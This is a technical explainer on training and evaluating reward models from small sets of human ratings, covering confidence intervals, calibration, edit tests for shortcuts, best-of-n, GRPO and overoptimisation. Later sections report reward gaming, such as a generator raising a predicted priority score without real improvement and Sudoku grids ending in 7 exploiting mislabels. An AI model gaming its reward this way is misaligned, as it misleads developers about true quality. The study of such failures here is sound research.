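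RM-NLHF adds a bonus when the choice is right and the critique matches the human one. Only some pairs have human critiques, so the method trains another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the others. It keeps updating MetaRM because the critiques change during training.

Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but that doesn't match its seven scores.) Giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques did worse than never giving it, probably because equally good answers then earned different rewards.

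Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use critiques in more detail. They had 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000, or 20%, came with human critiques. From these, a language model learns to list the key points that a good critique of any pair should cover. Another checks whether the reward model's critique gets each point right (m), misses it (u) or gets it wrong (e). The bonus depends on

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

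A critique that gets two points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If the reward model picks the wrong response in every attempt at a pair, it also receives this list of faults and tries again, without being told which response is better.

| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
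| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF barely helped, while EnGRICH gained about three points. When Li and colleagues used key points only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma 3's average fell to 67.4, the same as with no critiques. The benefit therefore came from extending the critiques to the rest of the data, which fits with the partial bonus failing in RM-NLHF.

Results improved as the number of critiques rose from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. For a project with 800 texts, 20% would be only 160 critiques, far below the smallest nonzero number tested. The method also relied on a large language model to turn human critiques into key points. A small team would probably get more from using its 160 critiques to improve the label definitions, or from giving them to a judge as PrivacyAlign does.

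### Reading reactions from conversations

If a chatbot already has users, their next messages may show what they thought of its last reply. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify such messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. At those rates, 5,000 messages would include about 850 negative ones and 50 positive ones.

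To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive when the same user had reacted well to a similar message nearby. After they removed the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 examples on a four-level scale. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reaction would be above each level, and added these chances together:

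reward = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on users' reactions scored 69.7% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs scored 54.0%. On RewardBench, however, the smaller model scored 86.0% and the larger one 95.1%. Users' reactions can evidently teach a model something useful about substance, though a language model had to interpret each reaction.

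Reactions can also be unfair. Some users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to score refusals low in general. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on comparisons where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% where answering was right. A small group of consistent mistakes can harm a reward model far more than the same number of random ones.

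Users, like raters, can miss errors, and a follow-up question may show confusion instead of interest. A small project could use complaints to choose which texts its raters read next, and still have the raters give the verdict and labels.

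## Testing a reward model with few held-out ratings

If a reward model correctly predicts the raters' verdicts for 160 of the 200 test texts in the constructed dataset, its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar texts could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%. If a multi-label model scores three points higher than a binary one on a test this small, the developer learns very little about which is better.

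### Intervals for small test sets

The usual formula for confidence intervals relies on a normal approximation that fails when there are few texts. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula available in standard software.

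For 160 correct out of 200, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, so the choice of interval method hardly matters. It matters more for rare labels such as "biased", where recall depends on only six test texts.

| Biased texts found | Usual interval for recall | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 10% to 90% | 19% to 81% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% |
| 15 of 30 | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% |

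Six examples are too few to tell a poor bias head from a good one. The head described earlier flagged eight texts, three of them correctly, and had an F1 of 0.43. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues give for F1 produces an interval from 0.17 to 0.70.

These intervals also assume that the test texts are independent, but the 200 texts answer only 50 questions. If the model's correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between texts that answer the same question, the 200 texts give about as much information as 125 independent ones, and the interval for accuracy widens to plus or minus seven percentage points.

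### Comparing two models on the same texts

A paired comparison removes some of the uncertainty because both models are tested on the same easy and hard texts. Suppose the binary model gets 160 texts right and the multi-label model gets 166.

| | Multi-label model right | Multi-label model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Binary model right | 150 | 10 |
| Binary model wrong | 16 | 24 |

If each model had its own set of 200 texts, the uncertainty in the three-point difference would be 7.6 points either way. Testing both models on the same texts reduces it to about five, so the interval runs from −2 to +8. By McNemar's test, two equally good models would split their 26 disagreements at least this unevenly about a third of the time. At this rate of disagreement, a developer would need roughly 1,100 test texts for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

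In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many statistical methods on samples of 15 to 100 items. He recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, because they were almost always too narrow. In one demonstration with eight prompts and 20 test items, the highest-scoring prompt was an inferior one 43% of the time. A developer who tries eight settings for a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one can make the same mistake.

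Cross-validation applies the five-group method described earlier to all 250 questions, so all 1,000 texts serve as test texts. This narrows the interval for 80% accuracy to about 2.5 points either way and raises the number of biased test texts from 6 to 30.

The five models share most of their training data, though, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. If the developer also uses these results to choose settings, those settings will look better than they are. Repeating the process with ten random divisions shows how much the result depends on the division, but the 10,000 predictions are still checked against the same 1,000 verdicts.

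### Adding a language model's verdicts

A language model acting as a judge can give verdicts on thousands more texts, but its mistakes would bias the test. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct that bias:

corrected average = judge's average on all texts + average of (human − judge) on the texts people rated

Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 2,000 texts, including the 200 that people rated. The reward model agrees with the judge on 86% of all the texts and 85% of the 200. It agrees with the human verdicts on 80% of the 200. The corrected accuracy is 86 + (80 − 85) = 81%.

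Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the result is worth:

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of texts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's values and the human ones. When measuring a reward model's accuracy, those values are "right" and "wrong", and ρ may be lower than the correlation between the verdicts themselves. For example, if the judge and raters agree on 85% of texts and each approves 60%, ρ² is 0.47 for the verdicts. If the reward model matches the judge on 80% of texts and the raters on 80%, ρ² for its accuracy is only 0.28. The 200 human labels then give the same precision as 268 would without the judge, and the interval narrows from ±5.5 points to ±4.8.

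That is a modest gain, and Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. He also advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition, choosing the texts to label at random, and adjusting the judge's prompt only on other texts.

The correction can be necessary even when the judge agrees well with human raters. In one of Arawjo's examples, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their average grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters (weighted kappa of 0.66), and a standard test on the models' raw grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). But trained raters' grades for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The corrected test, which used 30 human-graded essays per topic, also found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

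Newer methods don't require a simple random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes approaches that select the texts for which human labels should be most informative, then weight each label by the inverse of its text's chance of selection. It also discusses confidence sequences, which stay valid if a developer checks the results after every batch and stops early, whereas ordinary confidence intervals generally don't. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to ranking language models, and gives the judge almost no weight where its predictions don't help.

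### Choosing what to measure

A reward model can have high accuracy and still be useless for best-of-n. Suppose that raters approve 90% of explanations for easy questions and 30% for hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that uses only the question can predict approval for every easy question and rejection for every hard one. It will be right 80% of the time, but it will give all four explanations of why ice floats the same score.

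| What the developer wants to know | Measure | Result without learning anything useful |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict verdicts? | Accuracy | 60%, by always answering "helpful" |
| Can it choose among answers to one question? | Share of same-question pairs ranked correctly | 50% |
| Are its probabilities reliable? | Calibration error | 0, by always predicting 60% |
| Does a head find a rare fault? | F1 for that label | 0.06, by flagging every text as biased |

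*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same point about overall correlations, which often reflect mostly differences between prompts. Scores can also rank texts well within each prompt but poorly across prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves every same-prompt ranking unchanged, but can change which texts a developer keeps when selecting the top 30% of texts pooled from all the prompts.

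The 50 test questions have 300 same-prompt pairs of answers, but in the example with easy and hard questions, only about 90 of those pairs would have one helpful and one unhelpful answer. With so few, the share ranked correctly would be uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, the developer sorts the test texts into groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its texts that raters approved. The following results for the 200 test texts are invented.

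| Average prediction | Texts | Found helpful | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.92 | 70 | 58 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of texts in each group, is 0.067. A perfectly calibrated model would still average about 0.045 on a test this small, because the share of approved texts in each group varies by chance. The result is weak evidence of poor calibration, although the high predictions look overconfident. For comparison, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors between 0.05 and 0.27 for three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench.

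A developer can often correct poor calibration by replacing the score s with a × s + b and fitting only a and b. Peng and colleagues fitted both numbers for their reward model on half of a benchmark and found a calibration error below 0.03 on the other half. In a small project, it is better to fit them on the development sets and keep all 200 test texts for checking.

Calibration matters if the developer sets a threshold or multiplies probabilities together. It doesn't affect best-of-n.

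### Comparing models trained on different labels

A binary model with 75% accuracy may be better than a multi-label model with 84%. The binary model predicts whether a response is rated helpful, and always answering "helpful" would be right 60% of the time. The multi-label model's accuracy is averaged over three labels, and always answering "accurate, clear, not biased" would also give 84%.

Both models need to be tested against the same target. New overall helpfulness ratings from people are usually the best choice because they are closest to what the developer wants to predict. The raters should see only the text and the helpfulness question. If they also rated accuracy and clarity, they might weigh those qualities more heavily, which would favour the multi-label model.

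The developer must also choose the rule for combining the labels before looking at the test results. A combined score has no natural cutoff between helpful and unhelpful, so the developer should either fit a cutoff on the development sets or compare the models on pairs of answers to the same question. Measuring only accuracy may hide a benefit of richer feedback. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained on graded preferences was better calibrated and made less extreme predictions when the difference between two texts was subtle.

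A fair comparison of formats should give each model training data that took the same rater time. With the timings assumed earlier for long texts, the binary model would then train on about 46% more texts than the multi-label one. Training both models on the same 800 texts instead tests whether the labels add anything once they have been collected.

If little rater time is left for testing, each model can select the answer it scores highest from the four for each test question. Raters then compare the two selected answers without knowing which model chose which. If the models agree on 30 of the 50 questions, raters need to judge only 20 pairs. This tests the choice a reward model makes in best-of-n, but 20 pairs can reveal only a large difference between the models.

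### How rater disagreement limits the score

Even a perfect model can't reach 100% when the test labels contain mistakes. If the model is right with probability m, a rater is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

If raters are right 80% of the time, a perfect model would score 80% against their ratings, and a model that scores 75% would be right about 92% of the time. Tested against majority votes of three such raters, which are right 89.6% of the time, the second model would score about 83%. The developer therefore has to account for the number of raters per text when comparing results from tests where it differs.

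*TASTE* (2026) reports a ceiling of this kind for graphic designs, with five people judging each pair. On average, a rater picked at random from the five matched the majority 74.1% of the time. A model that always chose the majority's favourite on clear pairs and guessed on closely divided ones would score 76.7%. *TASTE* advises treating any score above 78% as suspect, because test answers have probably leaked into training or the labels are faulty.

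For attribute ratings, the highest correlation a model can reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a single rating has reliability r, the ceiling with k ratings per item is

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.138 for a single person's rating of how safe a street looks. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest correlation a model could reach with the average ratings is 0.74. With one rating per image, it would be 0.37. A correlation of 0.35 could therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on the number of ratings per image.

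If a ceiling is calculated from the same ratings as the model's score, it can partly reflect random errors in those ratings. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by estimating the ceiling from half of each item's raters and testing the model against the other half. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the method treats that as a sign of an error in the test, such as leaked labels, rather than superhuman performance. With three raters per text, a small project can estimate the ceiling only roughly, but that is enough to tell whether 75% leaves much room for improvement.

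### Testing whether length raises the score

Comparing a model's score with the ceiling doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut. A simple first check is to compare the scores it gives to long and short texts that received the same verdict from raters. In the constructed example, where clear explanations tended to be longer, raters would have rejected about 34 long texts and 46 short ones in the test set. If the model scores the long ones much higher, it may be rewarding length.

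However, most of the long rejected texts in that example are clear but inaccurate, while most of the short ones are accurate but unclear, so the model could be rewarding clarity rather than length. The developer can distinguish between the two explanations by changing only the length of a text.

### Editing one quality at a time

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another by editing the responses. A language model trained for the task proposes an explanation, such as "presents the answer in a more organized format". Another language model then adds that quality to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

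They tested three explanations for each of 300 new pairs of responses. The table shows the share that passed both tests.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o's explanations | Best version of RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If edits moved the scores up or down at random, roughly a quarter of explanations would pass, so the fixed list did no better than chance. Even the best method failed more than half the time. A plausible explanation of what a reward model scores highly is therefore of little use until someone has tested it.

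One of the paper's examples shows how a reward model can miss a mistake by relying on a shortcut, in this case the presence of a step-by-step explanation. For the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, one response gave v = 4 and another worked through several steps to reach v = 24. Both are wrong, since v is −1, but RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 2.4 and the second 4.8. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the second response lowered its score by 3.6.

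From 50 pairs, He and colleagues identified six possible shortcuts in RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
- covering topics beyond the question
- confident phrasing
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty

They then added these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better responses. Its score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data.

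A small team can make the edits by hand. Text B correctly explains that water expands as it freezes. Changing "expands" to "shrinks" makes the text false without affecting its length or style, so its score should fall. Adding a sentence that restates the first shouldn't raise the score. This test needs no new ratings, because the developer already knows which version is better. It also works with few texts, because each edited text is compared with its original. If padding raised the scores of 30 out of 40 texts, the interval for the share affected would be 60% to 86%, which is strong evidence of a shortcut.

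The edits need checking. When He and colleagues asked a language model to remove a quality, that model and one other rated the results about 8 out of 10 on average. The average rose above 9 when the model first located the words that expressed the quality.

### Measuring feature imprint

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly a reward model rewards many features at once. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, the public dataset about helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted

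score = αᵢ + Σₖ βₖtₖ + error

where αᵢ is a constant for each prompt, and tₖ is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βₖ, which they call the feature imprint, is the difference in score between texts with and without the feature when the other features are the same.

In a comparison of an earlier reward model with a version also trained on HH-RLHF, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The extra training evidently shifted the rewards towards the target of harmlessness, but the model still gave eloquent texts extra points. That alone doesn't prove a fault, since people may reasonably prefer eloquent replies.

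The newer model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. Some of those human choices may be doubtful. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one text, they matched the human choice in 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. The researchers also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style, which lowered the reward model's agreement with people from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the texts sounded had a statistically significant effect.

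A team with multi-label ratings can run the same regression on its raters' labels, adding length as a feature. If "clear" and length have large coefficients and "accurate" has a small one, the model has probably learned the wrong things. With 200 test texts and a residual standard deviation of 1 in the scores, the uncertainty would be about ±0.35 for the "accurate" coefficient and ±0.8 for "biased". Imprints are correlations, so the team should check any surprising one using edited texts.

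### Trying texts from a newer generator

All of these tests use texts like the ones people rated, but the generator may change because the developer replaces it or training on the reward alters what it writes. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overvalue some generators' texts. It compared how often a reward model favours each generator with how often people would, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Correcting the scores with texts from two generators also brought the scores for other generators closer to human preferences.

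A small team can have the new generator answer 100 questions that aren't in the training set and ask raters for one verdict on each answer. Suppose the reward model's average prediction is 0.80, but raters approve only 65 answers. The interval for the true approval rate is 55% to 74%, so the reward model's predictions are too high on average for the new answers. The team can then add some of these answers to the training set and keep the rest for another test.

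## Using the reward model to steer the generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n texts and leaves the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator so that it writes high-scoring texts more often. Both methods favor high scores, so they can produce texts that the reward model scores too highly.

### Best-of-n

Keeping the best of n texts makes high-scoring texts more likely than they were under the original generator. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new texts. For best-of-n it is approximately

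log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. With 16 texts, that is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

The formula can be derived by giving each text a rank u from 0 to 1, the share of the generator's texts that score lower. A single random text is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n texts. The average of log u over these texts is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Tied scores and repeated texts make the true divergence smaller.

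The next table shows how much quality best-of-n gains, in standard deviations, if quality and scores both follow a bell curve.

| n | Distance (nats) | Gain with a perfect reward model | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

Generating 64 texts instead of 16 takes four times as much compute per answer and adds only 0.29 with the weaker reward model. The correlation between answers to the same prompt is the one that matters here, as with other measures of best-of-n.

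*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) is a large-scale example. A language model wrote 100 candidate notes for a post on X by combining notes people had already proposed. A neural network trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings then predicted how a random panel of raters would judge each candidate. For each simulated rater, the network estimated the probability of each possible rating, and the method drew one at random from those probabilities, because always taking the most likely rating would have produced too many "helpful" ones. The usual Community Notes formula then turned the predicted ratings into a score.

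People preferred the winning candidate to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. Much of this preference came from combining several notes, but selection also helped. In a second experiment, people rated the winner more helpful than an unselected summary by the same language model 61.5% of the time. However, this selection relied on far more ratings than a small project has.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

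Best-of-n makes the developer pay for n texts each time someone wants one. Reinforcement learning moves that cost into training. To limit how far the generator drifts, the developer usually subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here R(y) is the reward for text y, and π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the current and starting generators write y. The average of the logarithm is the same KL divergence as before.

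If training reached the exact optimum, it would multiply the odds of generating one text rather than another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first text's reward minus the second's. With a reward difference of 0.2 and β at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold. With β at 0.01, they rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the generator would write almost nothing but the higher-scoring text. A useful β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

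Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training algorithm. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of k texts, and the algorithm compares each text's reward with the others:

advantage of text i = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes texts with positive advantages more likely and texts with negative advantages less likely. Suppose four explanations of why ice floats receive rewards of 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.203, so the advantages are −1.23, −0.49, 0.25 and 1.48.

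If all four texts received 0.65, every numerator would be zero, so the generator would learn nothing from that prompt, whether the texts were all excellent or all terrible. Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem. Rewards of 0.640, 0.646, 0.652 and 0.662 have the same relative spacing as the four above, so they produce the same advantages. If differences this small are just noise in the reward model, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them into a full-sized update.

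### When almost every text fails

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) show how easily rewards can become equal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter generator to answer questions about the heart. Each question came with a list of things a good answer should contain, such as advice to call emergency services, and often things it should avoid. A larger language model checked each answer against each item on the list.

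They compared eight ways of turning these checks into a reward, using 6,000 answers from training (1,000 steps with six answers each). The strictest was pass-or-fail, which rewarded an answer only if it met every positive criterion and violated no negative one. Only 21 of the 6,000 answers received a non-zero reward, though some of the others had earned around 90% of the available points.

Those 21 answers can belong to at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, so in at least 979 groups all six rewards were zero, which makes all six advantages zero too. The researchers applied the strict rule only to answers from other training runs and never trained a generator with it. The failure is therefore a prediction from the formula, though it seems a safe one.

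The two recommended rewards give partial credit, and 62.2% of answers received some credit under each. The "hybrid" reward gives up to 15 points in proportion to the positive criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for negative ones, and adds 5 for a perfect answer. With this reward, accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 36.2% to 49.8%. Accuracy reached 50.2% with the "complexity" reward, which also gives more points for questions with longer lists of criteria.

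That bonus probably had no effect, because it multiplies all six rewards for a question by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

Partial credit alone wasn't enough. Another of the eight rewards was never zero, but the generator trained with it didn't improve significantly. The two successful generators took nearly twice as long per answer as the original because they wrote more, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The same language model graded answers in training and in the final test. A clinician found 34 of 56 answers from the "complexity" version acceptable and judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them. She didn't review the original generator's answers for comparison.

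This is not a reason to avoid collecting yes-or-no ratings, because a reward model trained on them still gives graded scores. Equal rewards arise when the reward is pass-or-fail and nearly every text gets the same one. If each text independently had a 60% chance of being approved, all eight texts in a group would get the same reward less than 2% of the time. With a 95% chance, this would happen in about two thirds of groups.

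### Three reward models from 1,920 rated texts

The story-feedback study by Stahl and colleagues is one of the few published projects that cover the whole process at a small scale, from a modest set of human ratings to a steered generator that people then judged. The generator reads a short story and writes advice for its author.

The 1,920 rated texts came from an existing dataset in which eight language models had commented on stories. Some of the stories were damaged on purpose, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping the order of two. People had judged the comments on three qualities:

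- priority: does the advice identify the story's biggest problem?
- specificity: is it about this story in particular?
- actionability: would following it improve the story?

Stahl and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each quality, using a small encoder with a head that predicts one number between 0 and 1. They later compared the models' predictions with new ratings collected to evaluate the trained generators.

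| Reward model | Correlation, original dataset | Correlation, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.537 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.865 | 0.53 |
| Actionability | 0.651 | 0.42 |

All three correlations dropped by about a third or more on the new texts. Part of the drop may be statistical, because most of the new texts were good and differed less from one another. But these are the kind of texts the reward models scored during training. A panel of three much larger language models did no better, with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.23.

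The researchers then trained generators based on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each generator wrote eight pieces of advice per story, and the reward was the plain average of the three predictions. They used LoRA and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that in its original form leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The drift penalty was tiny (β = 0.002). At the optimum, raising a text's reward by 0.01 would multiply its odds by about 150, so the small learning rate and the limit of three passes probably did more than the penalty to restrain the generator. Each run took 16 to 22 hours on four high-end graphics cards.

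The predicted rewards rose for every generator, but the results were mixed when the three large language models judged the outputs in pairs. The Qwen generator improved greatly by both measures. With the shorter of two prompts, the Llama generator's average reward rose on all three collections of stories (from 0.883 to 0.970 on the first), but its ranking by the judges fell on all three.

#### Rewarding one quality at a time

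The researchers also trained versions of the Gemma generator without some of the rewards. This table gives the judges' average rank for each version, where lower is better.

| Reward used in training | StoryFeedback | Storal | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4.53 | 5.86 | 5.00 |
| Priority only | 5.94 | 5.47 | 6.48 |
| Specificity only | 4.18 | 4.01 | 4.26 |
| Actionability only | 3.08 | 2.15 | 3.10 |
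| Priority and specificity | 5.71 | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| Average of all three | 4.03 | 5.44 | 4.13 |

Training the generator on priority alone raised the predicted priority score from 0.668 to 0.969 on the first collection and by nearly as much on the other two. But on two of the three collections, the judges ranked this trained generator below the untrained one. Training on actionability alone gave the best rank on all three.

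Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then each rated the same 600 pieces of advice from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, average of all three | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

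Both trained versions were significantly more constructive than the untrained one, which is encouraging for 1,920 ratings. But the version trained on actionability alone scored 4.01, while the version trained on the average of all three scored 3.69. The actionability version scored higher even on priority.

Averaged over the three collections, training on all three rewards raised predicted priority from 0.67 to 0.87, but the human rating only moved from 4.23 to 4.24. The human rating could have risen further, since the actionability version reached 4.45. The generator had evidently learned to raise its predicted priority score without getting better at finding a story's main problem.

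Two differences could explain why actionability did best. First, the priority model was the least accurate of the three, so it gave the generator the most errors to exploit. Second, actionability was the quality most closely related to the raters' overall judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.556, compared with 0.452 for priority and 0.226 for specificity. Specificity had the most accurate reward model, but the untrained generator already scored close to the top of the scale. The study can't separate these explanations, because it didn't include training with an accurate priority model or an inaccurate actionability model.

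Adding another label to the reward also adds the mistakes of the head that predicts it, and choosing weights doesn't remove them. Nobody could have known from the 1,920 ratings alone that actionability would do best, because the ratings included no overall verdict to compare it with.

#### What an agreement of 0.31 means

The five raters' agreement was only 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters and for graded scales. If one rater's reliability is roughly 0.31, the average of five has a reliability of 0.69, and even a perfect reward model could reach a correlation of only about 0.83 with that average.

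Low agreement between raters matters less for comparing generators. Each generator's score is an average over 150 pieces of advice and 750 ratings, so random differences between raters mostly cancel out. A preference shared by all five raters would still affect the scores. If they all liked concrete suggestions more than most writers do, they would favour the actionability version. The significance tests compare each trained version with the untrained one, and the study doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the gap between 4.01 and 3.69 could be due to chance variation between training runs.

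### Overoptimisation

As a developer keeps pushing predicted reward up, true quality often rises at first, then levels off or falls, an effect called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People couldn't have rated enough texts for the experiment, so a large reward model supplied the "true" scores instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and tracked how the "true" score changed.

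Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator:

- best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the drift penalty). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or choosing the best of roughly 150 texts. Beyond that point, drawing more texts makes the chosen one worse.

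Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size hardly did better than chance. That threshold mostly no longer applies, because the experiment trained whole language models on the comparisons, whereas a linear head on a modern frozen model can learn a good deal from 1,500 labels. The story study also obtained a real improvement from 1,920 ratings. The drift penalty didn't raise the true score that the generator could reach at a given distance.

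The gains in the best-of-n table keep rising because bell-curve errors can't make them fall. They would fall only if rare texts had very large errors. Suppose one text in 200 contains something that the reward model scores above everything else, although people would reject it. The chance that best-of-n picks such a text is 2% with 4 texts, 8% with 16, 27% with 64 and 92% with 500. A test on 200 ordinary texts would include about one such text.

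Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found a partial remedy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. In a simulated set-up like the 2022 one, this almost eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-n, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With linear heads, a small team can fit five reward models in a few minutes, but five heads trained on the same 800 ratings will share any mistake the raters made consistently.

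### How a few wrong labels take over the output

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* how easily a generator can game its reward. They used Sudoku grids as texts because a program can check whether a grid is valid. The generator received the first part of a grid and had to complete it.

The training set had a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the whole set) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in a 7. The reward model was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it also classified as valid all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried.

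During reinforcement learning, the share of grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%. The average reward passed 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. When a generator was trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid. Reinforcement learning can turn a rare mistake in the data into the normal output, whereas imitation repeats the mistake about as often as it occurs in the data.

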